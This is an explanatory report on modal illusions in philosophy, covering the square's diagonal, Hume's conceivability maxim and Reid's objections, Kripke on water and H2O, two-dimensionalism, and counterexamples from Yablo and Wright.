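# Modal illusions: things that seemed conceivable but proved impossible

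## What a modal illusion is

No unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. Such a unit seems possible because, whenever one fails, there are always smaller ones to try. But suppose a unit fits *m* times into the side and *n* times into the diagonal. If *m* and *n* have a common factor, a larger unit removes it, so we can assume they have none. By Pythagoras' theorem, *n*² = 2*m*². Then *n*² is even, so *n* is even, say *n* = 2*k*. This gives 4*k*² = 2*m*², so *m*² = 2*k*², and *m* is even as well. Both numbers are therefore divisible by 2, which contradicts the assumption that they have no common factor, so no such unit could exist.

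A *modal illusion* is a mistaken appearance of this sort, about what could or could not be the case. (In logic, "modal" means "concerning possibility and necessity.") The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Illusions* traces current interest in the subject to the American philosopher Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1972). In most of the cases that philosophers discuss, as with the square, something impossible seems possible.

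Something can also seem necessary when it is not. Kripke's example is light. The sun would still have given off light if every animal had been blind. But people identify light by seeing it, and the two are so closely connected that it can seem as if light could not exist without looking like light to somebody.

These errors matter because many arguments start from what somebody finds possible. Descartes could imagine that he was wrong about having a body but not that he was wrong about being a thinking thing, and he argued from there that his mind could exist without his body. If what he imagined only seemed possible, the argument fails at its first step. A highly capable AI agent with a fixed and arbitrary goal, which many people find easy to imagine, may also only seem possible.

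### Kinds of possibility

"Possible" is an ambiguous word, and three of its senses matter here.

A state of affairs is *conceptually possible* if the concepts that describe it do not rule it out, meaning that we cannot refute it by reflection alone. For example, a bachelor with nine cats is conceptually possible, but a married bachelor is not.

Something is *metaphysically possible* if it really could have been the case, given what the things involved are. Alex Byrne (2007) uses Richard Nixon as an example in *Possibility and Imagination*. Nixon could have been an accountant, but it is much harder to see how that very human being could have been a poached egg, and Kripke holds that he could not have been one.

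Something is *physically possible* if it is compatible with the actual laws of nature. For example, a spacecraft could travel at half the speed of light but not at twice that speed.

Something can be possible in one sense and impossible in another. Most philosophers think that the laws of nature could have been different, and if they are right, the spacecraft that outruns light is metaphysically possible though physically impossible. A minority hold that the laws could not have been different, and for them metaphysical and physical possibility coincide. It is conceptually possible that Nixon was a poached egg, at least on Kripke's view of names. Someone who saw "Nixon" on a list, with no idea what it named, could not work out by reflection alone that the bearer was not an egg. Yet given what Nixon in fact was, he could not have been one.

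The unit that fits both side and diagonal is impossible in all of these senses, because reflection alone refutes it. Most people cannot see this until someone shows them the proof, so it helps to distinguish *conceivable* from "conceptually possible". Something is conceivable for a thinker if they can suppose or imagine it in some detail without noticing a contradiction. Conceivability therefore depends on how far the thinker has reasoned. The common unit was conceivable to anyone who had not yet seen the proof, even though it was conceptually impossible all along.

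Anyone who says that something has turned out to be impossible should therefore say in which sense. A physicist can show that no craft can outrun light without showing that the laws of nature could not have been different, whereas the square would be impossible under any laws. The sense also determines whether there was an illusion at all. Someone who thinks that faster-than-light travel could have existed under different laws is probably not mistaken, but someone who thinks that a clever enough engineer could build the ship tomorrow is.

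People also say "possible" when they mean "possible for all anyone knows". Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has no known proof or counterexample, so it is natural to say that it may be true and may be false. But one of the two is impossible in the strongest sense, and the speaker does not know which. Barbero, Iacona and Voltolini (2017), in *Thinking the (Im)possible*, credit Kripke with separating this "epistemic" possibility from the metaphysical kind, and they suggest treating it in general as an illusion of possibility. That seems too harsh on a person who is only admitting ignorance. The illusion begins when he mistakes his ignorance for an insight that the conjecture could have been either true or false.

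A truth is *a priori* if someone can know it by reflection alone, as with 18² = 324, and *a posteriori* if knowing it takes experience, as with John McCain's defeat in the American presidential election of 2008. Kripke argued that some a priori truths could have been false and that some a posteriori truths are necessary, though it is tempting to assume that the a priori truths are exactly the necessary ones.

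Suppose someone introduces "one metre" as a name for the length that a certain stick actually has. He then knows without measuring that the stick is one metre long. But the stick could have been longer, for instance if someone had heated it, so this truth is a priori but not necessary. Conversely, chemists had to discover that water is H2O, yet on Kripke's account this is a necessary truth. Modal illusions can therefore differ in what it takes to dispel them. Anybody could find a proof that dispels the one about the square just by thinking, while a person who thinks that water could have been some other substance needs, among other things, an empirical fact.

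### Hume's principle and Reid's objection

In *Of the ideas of space and time*, a part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume described it as an established maxim of metaphysics that "whatever the mind clearly conceives includes the idea of possible existence". He also put this as the claim that nothing people imagine is absolutely impossible. Many arguments from imagination rely on this principle. Hume's examples are a golden mountain, which people can form an idea of and may conclude could exist, and a mountain without a valley, which they can form no idea of and so regard as impossible.

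The two mountains illustrate different inferences, one from "conceivable" to "possible" and the other from "inconceivable" to "impossible". *Reid and Mill on Hume's Maxim of Conceivability* treats them separately, since Thomas Reid attacked the first and John Stuart Mill, in the following century, attacked the second. The first is the one that matters for things like the common unit, which people conceive of but which cannot exist.

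Hume applied the maxim immediately. He held that the mind's idea of an extended thing has only finitely many parts, the smallest of them indivisible. He argued that this idea therefore contains no contradiction, so extension really could be like that, and every supposed proof that space is infinitely divisible must contain a mistake. This is a bold use of the principle, because it sets what someone can conceive against what geometers claim to have proved. It also conflicts with the proof that no unit fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. If a line were a row of finitely many indivisible points of equal size, the point would be such a unit. Hume answered, later in the same part of the *Treatise*, that geometry is not exact enough at that scale for its demonstrations to count. Few people have been willing to accept this view of geometry.

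Reid replied in 1785, in *Theories about conception* and the chapter that follows it in his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man*. He wrote that philosophers had accepted the maxim for more than a hundred years and that he knew of no one who had dissented. He suspected that it was a remnant of Descartes' rule that whatever one clearly and distinctly perceives is true. On his account, when people saw that they could clearly conceive falsehoods, they gave up the rule as a test of truth but kept it as a test of possibility.

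Reid began by asking what it means to conceive a proposition. If it means understanding the proposition, the maxim is false. Reid understood the claim that two sides of a triangle are together equal to the third as well as he understood the claim that they are together greater, yet the first claim is impossible. A defender may reply that Reid could not conceive the first claim *to be true*. If conceiving a claim to be true means supposing it true and drawing consequences from it, Reid could do that. If it means giving the claim some small degree of assent, the maxim implies that whatever anybody half believes is possible, and experience refutes that. If it means judging the claim to be possible, the maxim implies that whatever people judge possible is possible, but people contradict one another about what is possible.

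Reid added that the denial of every necessary truth is impossible, and that nobody can understand the truth without understanding its denial. Someone who believes that two and three must make five also understands what it would be for them not to. Reid pointed out that Hume himself had written that a person who disagrees with someone conceives both sides of the question.

The remaining arguments come from the practice of mathematicians. Euclid asks his reader to conceive a straight line that joins two points on a circle and passes outside the circle, and then derives an absurdity from it. A reader who could not conceive the line could not follow the proof. Eminent mathematicians disagreed about whether anyone could square the circle, and none of them tried to settle the matter by checking whether he could conceive it. Reid also used the case of the square and its diagonal. He thought it easy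 to conceive that somewhere in the infinite series of numbers and fractions, two stand in the ratio of side to diagonal, though a proof shows that none do.

Much of this doesn't count against Hume's maxim, because he wrote "clearly conceives". As Byrne observes, those who treat imagination as a guide to possibility distinguish it from merely supposing or entertaining a thought. The triangle and Euclid's line show that people can understand and suppose impossible things, which most defenders of the maxim would grant.

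The diagonal is harder to dismiss. A person can picture laying a very fine ruler along the side of a square and then along its diagonal, with a mark meeting the corner each time. This is more than supposing, and someone who doesn't know the proof will notice nothing wrong. The defender can correctly reply that the picture was never clear enough, since no picture can show that the marks meet the corners *exactly*. But "clearly" now means something like "in enough detail to reveal any hidden contradiction", and a thinker cannot tell by introspection whether they have reached that point. The maxim can still be defended in this form, but it gives little help in finding out whether a particular thing is possible.

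Reid held that whatever is actual is possible, and whatever contradicts a necessary truth is impossible. He concluded that anyone who claims to know what is possible beyond these limits has the burden of proof. Being able to conceive of something doesn't count as an argument that it is possible. His example was the claim that God could have made a world of sentient and rational creatures without any evil in it. Reid allowed that this might be true, but asked how anybody knows it.

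People seem to know quite a lot about what could have happened, more than this would allow if taken strictly. Boardman and Schoonen (2025), in *Core Imagination*, start from the fact that adults with no special training know plenty about what is and is not possible, and they note that both philosophers and cognitive scientists trace some of this knowledge to imagination. Byrne rejects imagination as a general guide but accepts that it plays a part here. For example, one can find out whether movers could have taken a piano up the stairs instead of through the window by imagining them turning it round the bend in the staircase. This works because the person imagining it keeps to what he knows about pianos and staircases. If he ignores that knowledge, he can just as easily imagine the piano turning into a butterfly and flying up.

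### Byrne's stricter definition

So far, "modal illusion" has meant any false appearance about what is possible or necessary. Byrne uses a stricter standard, modelled on visual illusions. The textbook case is the Müller-Lyer figure, in which one of two equal lines ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in arrowheads that point inwards. The line with the inward-pointing heads looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both. By this standard, there is a modal illusion only when something still appears possible to a person who is already convinced that it is impossible.

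It is debatable whether modal illusions exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "person in the know", who has read Kripke many times and accepts that water is necessarily H2O, but still has the feeling that it could have been something else. Byrne doubts that imagination can make something appear possible. He argues that when someone imagines a purple polar bear, what appears to them, if anything, is that there is such a bear. The thought that there *could* be one is a judgment they add, not part of the appearance. If Byrne is right, imagining is less like observing other possible worlds than many philosophers have thought. The person in the know may still have the feeling, but it would not come from the content of what they imagine.

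The square may fail the stricter test. Someone who has followed the proof may no longer be at all tempted to think that a small enough unit exists, just as someone who thought that 18² was 314 stops thinking so after redoing the calculation. Other readers may still feel tempted when they imagine smaller and smaller units. From here on, this report uses "modal illusion" in the wider sense, which covers both cases.

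Byrne's sense matters for judging how much evidence an appearance of possibility provides. If the appearance can persist after a proof that the thing is impossible, then the fact that something still seems possible after long thought is weak evidence that it is. An appearance that has survived serious attempts at refutation deserves more trust if such appearances usually fade once someone exposes the error.

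## Water, H2O and Kripke's explanation

The best-known modal illusion is that water could have been something other than H2O. Reflection alone cannot refute it, so Kripke needed both an argument that this is impossible and an explanation of why it seems possible. The argument starts from identity.

### Why a true identity could not have been false

Kripke's *Identity and Necessity* (1971) sets out a short derivation. The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus had published a version of it in 1947. The symbol □ means "necessarily".

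1. If *x* and *y* are the same thing, then whatever is true of *x* is true of *y*. So for any property *F*: if *x* = *y*, then if *x* has *F*, *y* has *F*.
2. Everything is necessarily identical with itself: □(*x* = *x*).
3. One property a thing can have is being necessarily identical with *x*. Putting this property in place of *F* in step 1 gives: if *x* = *y*, then if □(*x* = *x*), □(*x* = *y*).
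4. Step 2 guarantees that □(*x* = *x*), so we can drop that condition. This leaves: if *x* = *y*, then □(*x* = *y*). Nothing here depended on which things *x* and *y* were, so the result holds for everything.

Kripke counts a statement as necessary if it would be true in every situation in which the things it mentions exist. He includes the condition about existence because he might never have been born, and it is unclear whether "Kripke is Kripke" would then have been true.

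Step 4 is about things, not the phrases people use for them, so it allows for examples that can make the conclusion look obviously false. The first Postmaster General of the United States was the inventor of bifocals, but one man could easily have invented bifocals while another ran the post. Both phrases refer to Benjamin Franklin, who could not have failed to be Franklin but might never have invented anything.

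To get from things to sentences, we need to know what a phrase refers to when people talk about situations that never arose. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke calls a term a *rigid designator* if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. His example is "Aristotle was fond of dogs", which is true of an imagined history if that same man would have been fond of dogs, so "Aristotle" is rigid. The description "the last great philosopher of antiquity" is not rigid, because in a history where Aristotle died young, it could pick out somebody else. On the ordinary reading, "the last great philosopher of antiquity was fond of dogs" would then be true if that other person was fond of dogs.

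If both terms in a true identity statement are rigid designators, the statement is necessarily true. *Kripke on the necessary a posteriori I* argues for this by contradiction. Suppose that "*m* is *n*" is true but could have been false. Then *m* and *n* actually pick out the same thing, but in some possible situation they pick out different things. At least one of the terms must pick out something in that situation other than what it actually picks out, so it is not rigid.

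Whether ordinary names are rigid is a separate question about language, and no derivation in logic can answer it. Kripke thinks our intuitions about sentences like the one about Aristotle show that these names are rigid.

"Hesperus" is a name for a bright body people see in the evening, and "Phosphorus" for one they see in the morning. Both are the planet Venus. If the names are rigid, then Hesperus could not have failed to be Phosphorus, although people needed astronomy to find out that they are the same. People could have used the name "Phosphorus" for Mars, but we are describing that situation in our own language, in which "Phosphorus" names Venus. In that situation, Venus would still have been Venus, and people would have used one of its names for something else.

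### From planets to water

Kripke thinks that words for natural kinds, such as "gold" and "water", work much like names. In *Naming and Necessity* he imagines that the mountains which now contain gold had instead contained iron pyrites, or "fool's gold", which is a compound. He says this would not have made gold a compound, because those mountains would have contained no gold, only something that looked like it. Similarly, there could be a "fool's water" that looked, felt and tasted like water but had a different atomic structure, and it would not be water.

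Kripke also considers the reverse case. Soviet scientists had reported polywater, supposedly a form of water with very different properties. It later turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. Kripke says that if polywater was the same substance as water, it was water, however little it resembled tap water.

Hilary Putnam's version of the example has become the standard one. In it, the rivers and lakes of a planet called Twin Earth contain a liquid that people drink and wash with, and that nobody could tell from water without a laboratory. Putnam abbreviates its long, complicated chemical formula as XYZ. He agrees with Kripke that this liquid isn't water.

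This case needs a step that the case of Venus did not, because it is less clear what sort of thing "water" names than what "Hesperus" names. Speaks (2018), in *Theoretical identities*, suggests that people introduce a word like "water" by pointing to a sample and applying the word to everything of the same kind. "Same kind" could mean several things, so he adds the assumptions that "water" names a *chemical* kind and that nothing belongs to more than one chemical kind. Chemists then discover that the sample belongs to the kind H2O. It follows that the kind water is the kind H2O, and by the necessity of identity it could not have been any other kind.

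The conclusion does not follow without the assumption. If "water" applied to whatever clear, drinkable liquid filled the rivers, then XYZ would be water wherever it filled them.

Calling "water" rigid does not remove the need for this assumption, partly because it is hard to say what rigidity is for a general term. Speaks tries two definitions on the word "cat". On the first, a rigid term applies to the same things in every possible situation. "Cat" fails this, since there could have been no cats. On the second, if a rigid term applies to something in one situation, it applies to that thing in all of them. "Cat" may pass, but this does not rule out a cat that is not an animal, provided that it could not have been anything but a cat. So this kind of rigidity would not explain Kripke's other example, that cats have to be animals.

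Soames (2005), in *Kripke on Epistemic and Metaphysical Possibility*, thinks that Kripke's better argument does not rest on names at all. It combines a general claim about what is essential to a thing with an empirical fact. Kripke's own illustration was the lectern in front of him:

- If this lectern is not made of ice, then it is necessarily not made of ice.
- It is not made of ice.
- Therefore it is necessarily not made of ice.

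On this view, we can know the first premise a priori, but we have to look at or touch the lectern to know the second. The conclusion is therefore necessary but a posteriori. The argument about water has the same form. If a substance consists of H2O, then it necessarily does. Water consists of H2O, so water necessarily consists of H2O. Chemistry cannot establish this conclusion for someone who doubts the first premise.

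To support the first premise in the case of a wooden table, Kripke mostly asks his audience in *Naming and Necessity* how they would describe a certain situation. Someone could have made a table out of ice from the Thames, given it exactly the same appearance as the wooden one and put it in the same place. Kripke thinks that this would have been a different table.

In a footnote, he also sketches an argument about a table's origin. Suppose one carpenter makes table B from a block of wood while another makes table D from a second block. B and D are then distinct tables, and distinct things could not have been identical. So even if nobody had made a table from the first block, D would not have been B. Kripke concludes that B could not have come from the second block.

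The argument is ingenious, but it seems to assume that any table made from the second block would have been D. Someone who thinks that B could have come from that block will not accept this assumption. Kripke later wrote that the argument had problems he had not seen at the time, and that he had not been trying to prove claims about essence from a theory of reference alone.

### What people imagine instead

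If Kripke is right about water, Venus and the table, we still need to explain why it seems so natural to disagree. He imagines an objector who argues that, before anyone investigated, the table might have turned out to be made of ice. If it could have turned out that way, the objector continues, then it could have *been* that way, so it is not necessary that the table is not made of ice.

Kripke accepts the objector's principle but replies that, strictly speaking, this table could not have turned out to be made of ice. He says that somebody could have had just the same evidence while looking at a different table, in the same place and with the same look and feel, that was made of ice. The ice table is an *epistemic counterpart* of the wooden one, meaning a different thing that appears exactly the same. A person who claims that this table could have been made of ice has imagined something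 possible but described it wrongly.

The two names of Venus work in the same way. We can easily imagine an observer who sees one bright body in the evening and another in the morning, names them "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", and later finds that they are two planets. At first, his evidence could be exactly the same as our own astronomers'. But at least one of his planets is not Venus, so he has not discovered that Hesperus is distinct from Phosphorus. His case shows that two different bodies could have appeared in the positions where Venus in fact appears.

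Someone trying to imagine that water is not H2O may picture a chemist who analyses a sample from a river and finds XYZ. This scenario is coherent, because before the analysis the chemist knows only how the liquid looks, tastes and behaves, and XYZ could match water in all those respects. If Kripke is right, the liquid in the scenario is fool's water, a different substance that resembles water.

Kripke gives a general pattern for identities. Let R1 and R2 be rigid terms, and let D1 and D2 be the descriptions people first used to pick out what those terms name. "R1 is R2" is necessary if it is true. But "D1 is D2" may be contingent, since a different thing could have fitted one of the descriptions. People notice that "D1 is D2" could have been false and conclude that "R1 is R2" could have been false too. This pattern applies only when how a thing appears can differ from what it is. Kripke argues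 that the two cannot differ for pain, since anything that feels like pain is pain.

In *An Evaluation of Kripke's Account of the Illusion of Contingency*, Pérez Otero (2007) finds two explanations in Kripke's work besides the counterpart. One is that people confuse the claim that Hesperus is Phosphorus with the claim that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" name the same body, which could certainly have been false. The other is that people confuse necessity with apriority. They see that no one could have known a certain truth without experience, and they infer that it could have been false. Pérez Otero thinks this second confusion is what really explains the illusion, because people would have no reason to move from "D1 is D2" to "R1 is R2" unless they took a similarity in evidence for a similarity in what is possible.

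The case of Venus may also not belong with the others. According to Soames, if names have no descriptive meaning, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" expresses only that Venus is identical with itself, which anyone can know a priori. Astronomers needed evidence to find out that the two *names* stand for one planet. Because they needed evidence before accepting the sentence, Kripke concludes that they needed evidence for what it expresses.

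Soames objects to this move with one of Kripke's own examples. Pierre accepts the sentence "Londres est jolie" but rejects "London is pretty", because he does not realise that the city he read about in France is the one where he now lives. The two sentences express the same thing. If people accepted a sentence exactly when they believed what it expresses, Pierre would both believe and not believe that London is pretty. If Soames is right, the fact the astronomers did not know was about two names. The water case is more secure, because "water is H2O" ascribes a molecular structure to the substance and does not only identify it with itself.

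Soames also describes the thinker's state of mind differently. In his view, a person who has not yet examined the table can coherently conceive of *that very table* being made of ice. This is a way the world could conceivably be, though not a way it could have been. As people learn more about the actual world, they can rule out more of what they could conceive. He concludes that our guide to metaphysical possibility is conceivability together with knowledge of what is actual. On both his view and Kripke's, we should find out what the table is made of before deciding what it could have been made of.

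### Two ways of considering a world

David Chalmers and Frank Jackson have turned Kripke's explanation into a general theory of meaning called *two-dimensionalism*. An *intension* is a rule that specifies what an expression picks out in each possible world or, for a sentence, whether it is true there. Chalmers and Jackson hold that an expression has two intensions, because there are two ways to consider a possible world.

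*Two-dimensionalism and the necessary a posteriori* distinguishes two ways of considering a world. We consider it *as actual* when we ask "What if it turns out that our world is like this?" The *primary intension* is the rule that gives the answers. We consider it *as counterfactual* when we take the facts about our own world as given and ask "What if things had been like this instead?" Those answers make up the *secondary intension*.

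Chalmers uses "watery stuff" for the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers and lakes, whatever it may be. Here are the results for the sentence "water is H2O", given that in our own world the watery stuff is H2O:

| How one considers the world | World where the watery stuff is H2O | World where the watery stuff is XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| As actual (primary intension) | true | false |
| As counterfactual (secondary intension) | true | true |

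In the first row, we suppose that the liquid in our own rivers has been XYZ all along. Water is then XYZ, and "water is H2O" is false. In the second row, we already know that our rivers contain H2O, so "water" picks out H2O even when we talk about a world with XYZ in its rivers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the illusion arises because people conflate the two intensions. They take the "false" in the first row as the answer to the question in the second, which is whether water could have been something else.

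The second row depends on what chemists found. If they had found XYZ in our rivers, both its entries would be "false", and it would have been impossible for water to be H2O. The first row would be the same whatever they found. According to Chalmers and Jackson, anybody who understands the word "water" can work out the first row a priori, because they know that if the watery stuff around here is H2O then water is H2O, and that if it is XYZ then water is XYZ.

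This gives a neat account of how a sentence can be metaphysically necessary but not a priori, like "Water is H2O", or a priori but not necessary, like Kripke's sentence about the metre stick. A sentence is a priori if its primary intension is true at every world, and necessary if its secondary intension is.

Chalmers' notion of epistemic possibility is considerably idealised, because it excludes anything that enough reflection would rule out. A schoolboy who has not worked out 2⁷ may think it could be 64 or 256, but neither answer is an epistemic possibility in this sense. The worlds in the first row also need a "centre", which is a marked individual and time. If one galaxy contains both Earth and Twin Earth, a complete description of the galaxy does not determine which liquid "water" names unless we add the position of the person using the word.

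The most contentious part is a principle Chalmers calls *metaphysical plenitude*. It holds that if ideal reflection cannot rule out a sentence, the sentence is true in some metaphysically possible world, considered as actual. "Water is XYZ" fits the principle, since a world with XYZ in its rivers is possible. This amounts to a revised version of Hume's maxim, in which whatever a perfect reasoner can conceive corresponds to something possible, though the reasoner may describe it wrongly.

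Soames's account has no such guarantee, because it allows people to conceive coherently of states that the world could not have been in. Chalmers has also worked with a version of two-dimensionalism in which the first row contains only epistemic possibilities. That version still explains why "water is H2O" is informative, but it gives no reason to believe that anything people conceive of is really possible. The choice matters a great deal for arguments that start from conceivability, such as Chalmers's argument from zombies, imaginary beings physically like us but without consciousness. The explanation of the water case doesn't need plenitude, since a world with fool's water is possible on any of these views.

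### Is water without H2O really impossible?

All of these explanations assume that people are mistaken when they think water could have had a different composition. If they are right, there is no illusion to explain.

Putnam wrote as if the impossibility follows from how the word "water" works, once chemists have done their part. Salmon, in *How Things Have to Be*, argues that it doesn't. He reconstructs the reasoning with an extra premise that Putnam had left largely implicit. In simplified form:

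1. Necessarily, something is water if and only if it is a sample of the liquid that *this* (said while pointing to some water) is actually a sample of.
2. This is a sample of one particular liquid, and its chemical composition is two parts hydrogen to one part oxygen.
3. If any sample of a liquid has a certain chemical composition, then necessarily every sample of that liquid has it.
4. Therefore, necessarily, all water consists of two parts hydrogen to one part oxygen.

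The argument is valid. The first premise comes from the theory of reference and the second from chemistry. But the third is a claim about the essence of liquids, and neither field supports it. Someone could agree with Kripke and Putnam about the meaning of "water" and still hold that this liquid could have had another composition.

Salmon shows the gap with an invented word. Let "earthliquid" be short for "the liquid that covers most of the Earth's surface". Water is earthliquid, as people had to discover, and "water" is still rigid. But methane could have covered most of the Earth, so water is not necessarily earthliquid. The rigidity of "water" and the truth of the sentence are therefore not enough to make the sentence necessary. The third premise is needed to show that "H2O" differs from "earthliquid" in this respect.

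Penelope Mackie and Soames have defended ways of doing without it. Suppose we introduce "water" as a word for whatever has the same chemical composition as this sample, or the same properties that explain how it boils, freezes and dissolves things. Then the definition and the chemistry alone imply that all water is necessarily H2O. Salmon replies that "water" in ordinary English names a liquid, and that this definition introduces a different word, for which he suggests "waterchemistry". Anything with the composition H2O trivially has the composition H2O. Using the word "water" for that composition doesn't settle what water could have been, just as calling a medium pizza "extra large" doesn't make it bigger.

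Salmon's argument does not show that water could have lacked hydrogen, and he allows that the third premise may be true and may even be a priori. But the premise then needs support from elsewhere, and Kripke relies mainly on our judgments about fool's gold and fool's water. Those examples make a good case that looking like water is not enough to be water. They support the third premise less well, because they describe a different substance from the beginning. Someone who thinks this very liquid could have had another composition can agree that XYZ, as Putnam describes it, is something else.

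The chemistry is also a problem, because even pure liquid water is not simply a collection of H2O molecules. At room temperature, about two molecules in every billion are split into ions, which is why pure water conducts electricity slightly. The rest form weakly bonded clusters that break up and re-form within trillionths of a second. Philosophers of chemistry such as Paul Needham and Robin Hendry have argued that "water is H2O" is at best shorthand for something more complicated.

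Salmon's wording, "two parts hydrogen to one part oxygen", is still accurate, since splitting into ions leaves the overall proportions unchanged. But the proportions are not sufficient for being water, because a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen gas can have them too. Hendry suggests that water is the substance that forms when H2O molecules come together and interact, which keeps the connection with H2O and allows for the ions. The chemistry is therefore a reason to state Kripke's example more carefully, but it gives little reason to think that XYZ could have been water.

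Experiments on how people use the word "water" raise a different doubt. In 1994 the psychologist Barbara Malt asked people to estimate how much H2O various liquids contain, including some that they call water and some that they don't. The estimates for the two groups overlapped. For example, people thought tea contained more H2O than swamp water, though only swamp water is ordinarily called "water". Where a liquid comes from and what people use it for also seemed to matter. These results are a problem for the view that people call something water just because it contains enough H2O, but less of a problem for Kripke, who needs only the claim that nothing *without* H2O is water.

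Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe tested that more directly in 2020, in four experiments on cases like Twin Earth. Participants tended to say that the liquid there is water in one sense but not in another, whereas philosophers had generally assumed that ordinary people would agree it is not water. The researchers concluded that people have two standards for belonging to a natural kind, one based on underlying structure and the other on observable features. If so, a person who says that water could have been XYZ may be judging by observable features, and by that standard the remark is true. It expresses a modal illusion only if the person means the substance itself and the third premise of Salmon's reconstruction is correct.

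## Impossibilities that Kripke's explanation does not cover

Kripke explains why it seems that water could have been XYZ by pointing out that a watery liquid really could consist of XYZ. In *Textbook Kripkeanism & the Open Texture of Concepts*, Yablo (1998) rejects the claim that every modal illusion works like this. He calls the claim "textbook Kripkeanism" and takes no stand on whether Kripke ever held it.

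According to textbook Kripkeanism, whenever something impossible seems possible, the person has noticed a similar but real possibility and mistaken it for the impossible one. To find this substitute, we replace each name in the claim with the description by which people recognise what it stands for, so that "water" becomes "the clear, drinkable liquid around here". If the replacement changes nothing, or there is nothing to replace, then there is no substitute and, on this view, the claim must be possible if it seems possible.

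This would be a powerful test. Someone who can easily imagine a highly capable agent with an arbitrary goal could ask doubters what he is really imagining instead. If they had no answer, he would win the argument.

### Yablo's counterexample

Yablo starts from an argument for the existence of God that the American philosopher Charles Hartshorne gave in 1941. Hartshorne took God to be a being whose essence includes existence, so God could not just happen to exist. If such a being exists in any possible world, it exists there necessarily, so it exists in every possible world, including ours. God is therefore either necessary or impossible. But Hartshorne said that people can conceive of God, so God is not impossible and therefore exists.

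The usual reply is that conceiving of God shows only that God is conceptually possible, whereas Hartshorne needs metaphysical possibility. A textbook Kripkean can't say this without also naming the real possibility that people mistake for God's existence, and it is hard to see what that would be. Yablo then adds a second thing that people can conceive of, and the two together produce a contradiction:

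1. It is conceivable that there is a being whose essence includes existence.
2. There is no substitute that people could be mistaking for this. The claim contains no word like "water" that a description could replace.
3. So, by textbook Kripkeanism, there is a possible world with such a being in it.
4. It is also conceivable that there is nothing at all.
5. There is no substitute for this either.
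6. So, by textbook Kripkeanism, there is a possible world with nothing in it.
7. But if a being whose essence includes existence exists in one possible world, it exists in all of them. So 3 and 6 cannot both be true.

The problem does not depend on God existing. Yablo thinks that the same problem arises for numbers and pure sets, which would also have to exist in every possible world or in none. Denying that numbers exist does not solve the problem, because the contradiction comes from the concept of a number.

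The argument needs only a world that lacks the essentially existing being. We can imagine a world that contains a few rocks and no such being, and the same contradiction follows. This example avoids an apparent weakness in step 5, since people who try to imagine nothing at all often picture a dark, empty space and perhaps mistake it for nothing.

In a footnote, Yablo mentions the reply that when the two appearances conflict, we should trust the appearance that the being might not have existed. The argument would then prove that there is no God and there are no numbers, which seems too easy. The reply wouldn't save textbook Kripkeanism anyway, because it makes the possible existence of such a being an illusion with no substitute.

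A better defence is to require ideal reflection, as Chalmers does. Perhaps a perfect reasoner would find a contradiction in one of the two ideas, but nobody knows which one. A principle that applies only to perfect reasoners does not tell ordinary people which of their conceptions to trust.

### Different parents and Fermat's theorem

The problem for Kripke's explanation may not be limited to unusual entities like those in Yablo's example. Wright (2018), in *Counter-Conceivability Again*, discusses two cases that are more ordinary, which he first presented in 2002.

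Wright thinks that Kripke relied on what Wright calls the *Counter-Conceivability Principle*, which says that having an apparently clear and detailed conception of how *P* might be false is a good, though not conclusive, reason to think that *P* could have been false. The principle is close to Hume's maxim. When people objected that they could conceive of water without H2O, Kripke kept the principle and argued that they were conceiving of something else.

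In the first case, Wright imagines that he came from another planet, like Superman, and that the couple he takes for his biological parents adopted him. He can even imagine finding this out tomorrow. But Kripke holds that nobody could have had different parents. Kripke's explanation would have to be that Wright is imagining a "fool's self", someone who resembles him but has a different origin.

Wright replies that he does not pick himself out by any features that someone else could share. When he imagines being in the Grand Canyon, he imagines the canyon as he would see it, not a man there who looks like Crispin Wright. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, in which a woman thinks she could have been the daughter of the Queen of England. It would be strange to tell her that she had used the word "I" for somebody else without noticing.

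This case depends on Kripke's view that origins are essential, and the argument he sketched for the similar view about tables had a gap. Anyone who denies that origins are essential will say that Wright has imagined something possible. Wright's other case comes from mathematics, so it does not have this weakness.

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Wright imagines a sceptic who believes he can still conceive of finding a counterexample, or a mistake in Wiles' proof. Both are impossible, but the sceptic has not confused Fermat's theorem with a similar theorem.

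In 2002 Wright explained both cases by distinguishing two things a person might imagine. One is a situation in which *P* is false. The other is what it would be like if, impossibly, *P* were false or someone found it to be false. The sceptic has imagined what it would be like to find the theorem false, and he mistakes this for imagining a situation in which it is false. On this account the Counter-Conceivability Principle survives, because the sceptic never had a clear conception of the theorem being false.

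### Hale's reply

Wright's collaborator Bob Hale objected that the sceptic's conception leaves out too much. The sceptic can imagine headlines about a counterexample, but he cannot fill in the numbers, because no numbers would work. The principle is about clear and detailed conceptions, so a defender can admit that people conceive of impossible things hazily.

Wright answers that the sceptic's concepts are definite enough to provide the material for a clear conception. If someone wrote down a counterexample or a proof of manageable length, the sceptic would have to recognise it for what it was.

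This answer shows that the sceptic knows exactly what a counterexample would be, but not that he has imagined one. Similarly, someone can know exactly what it would be for a unit to divide both the side and the diagonal of a square evenly, yet picture only a very fine ruler. Hale seems to be right about the missing detail. But his reply makes the principle nearly useless in mathematics, since a conception with enough detail to satisfy him would already include the counterexample.

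Hale also doubted whether it makes sense to ask what things would be like if something impossible were true. On the standard theory, "if *A* were true, *B* would be true" holds when *B* is true in all the relevant possible worlds where *A* is true. If *A* is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional holds whatever *B* is. There would then be no particular way things would be if Fermat's theorem were false, and a person could imagine the theorem being false by imagining anything at all.

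Wright thinks this result counts against the standard theory. If the square root of 2 were rational, it would equal *m*/*n* for some whole numbers *m* and *n*, but it seems wrong to say that it would equal π. Several philosophers share his reaction, but they have not agreed on a better theory, and Wright concedes that his 2002 explanation is not yet secure.

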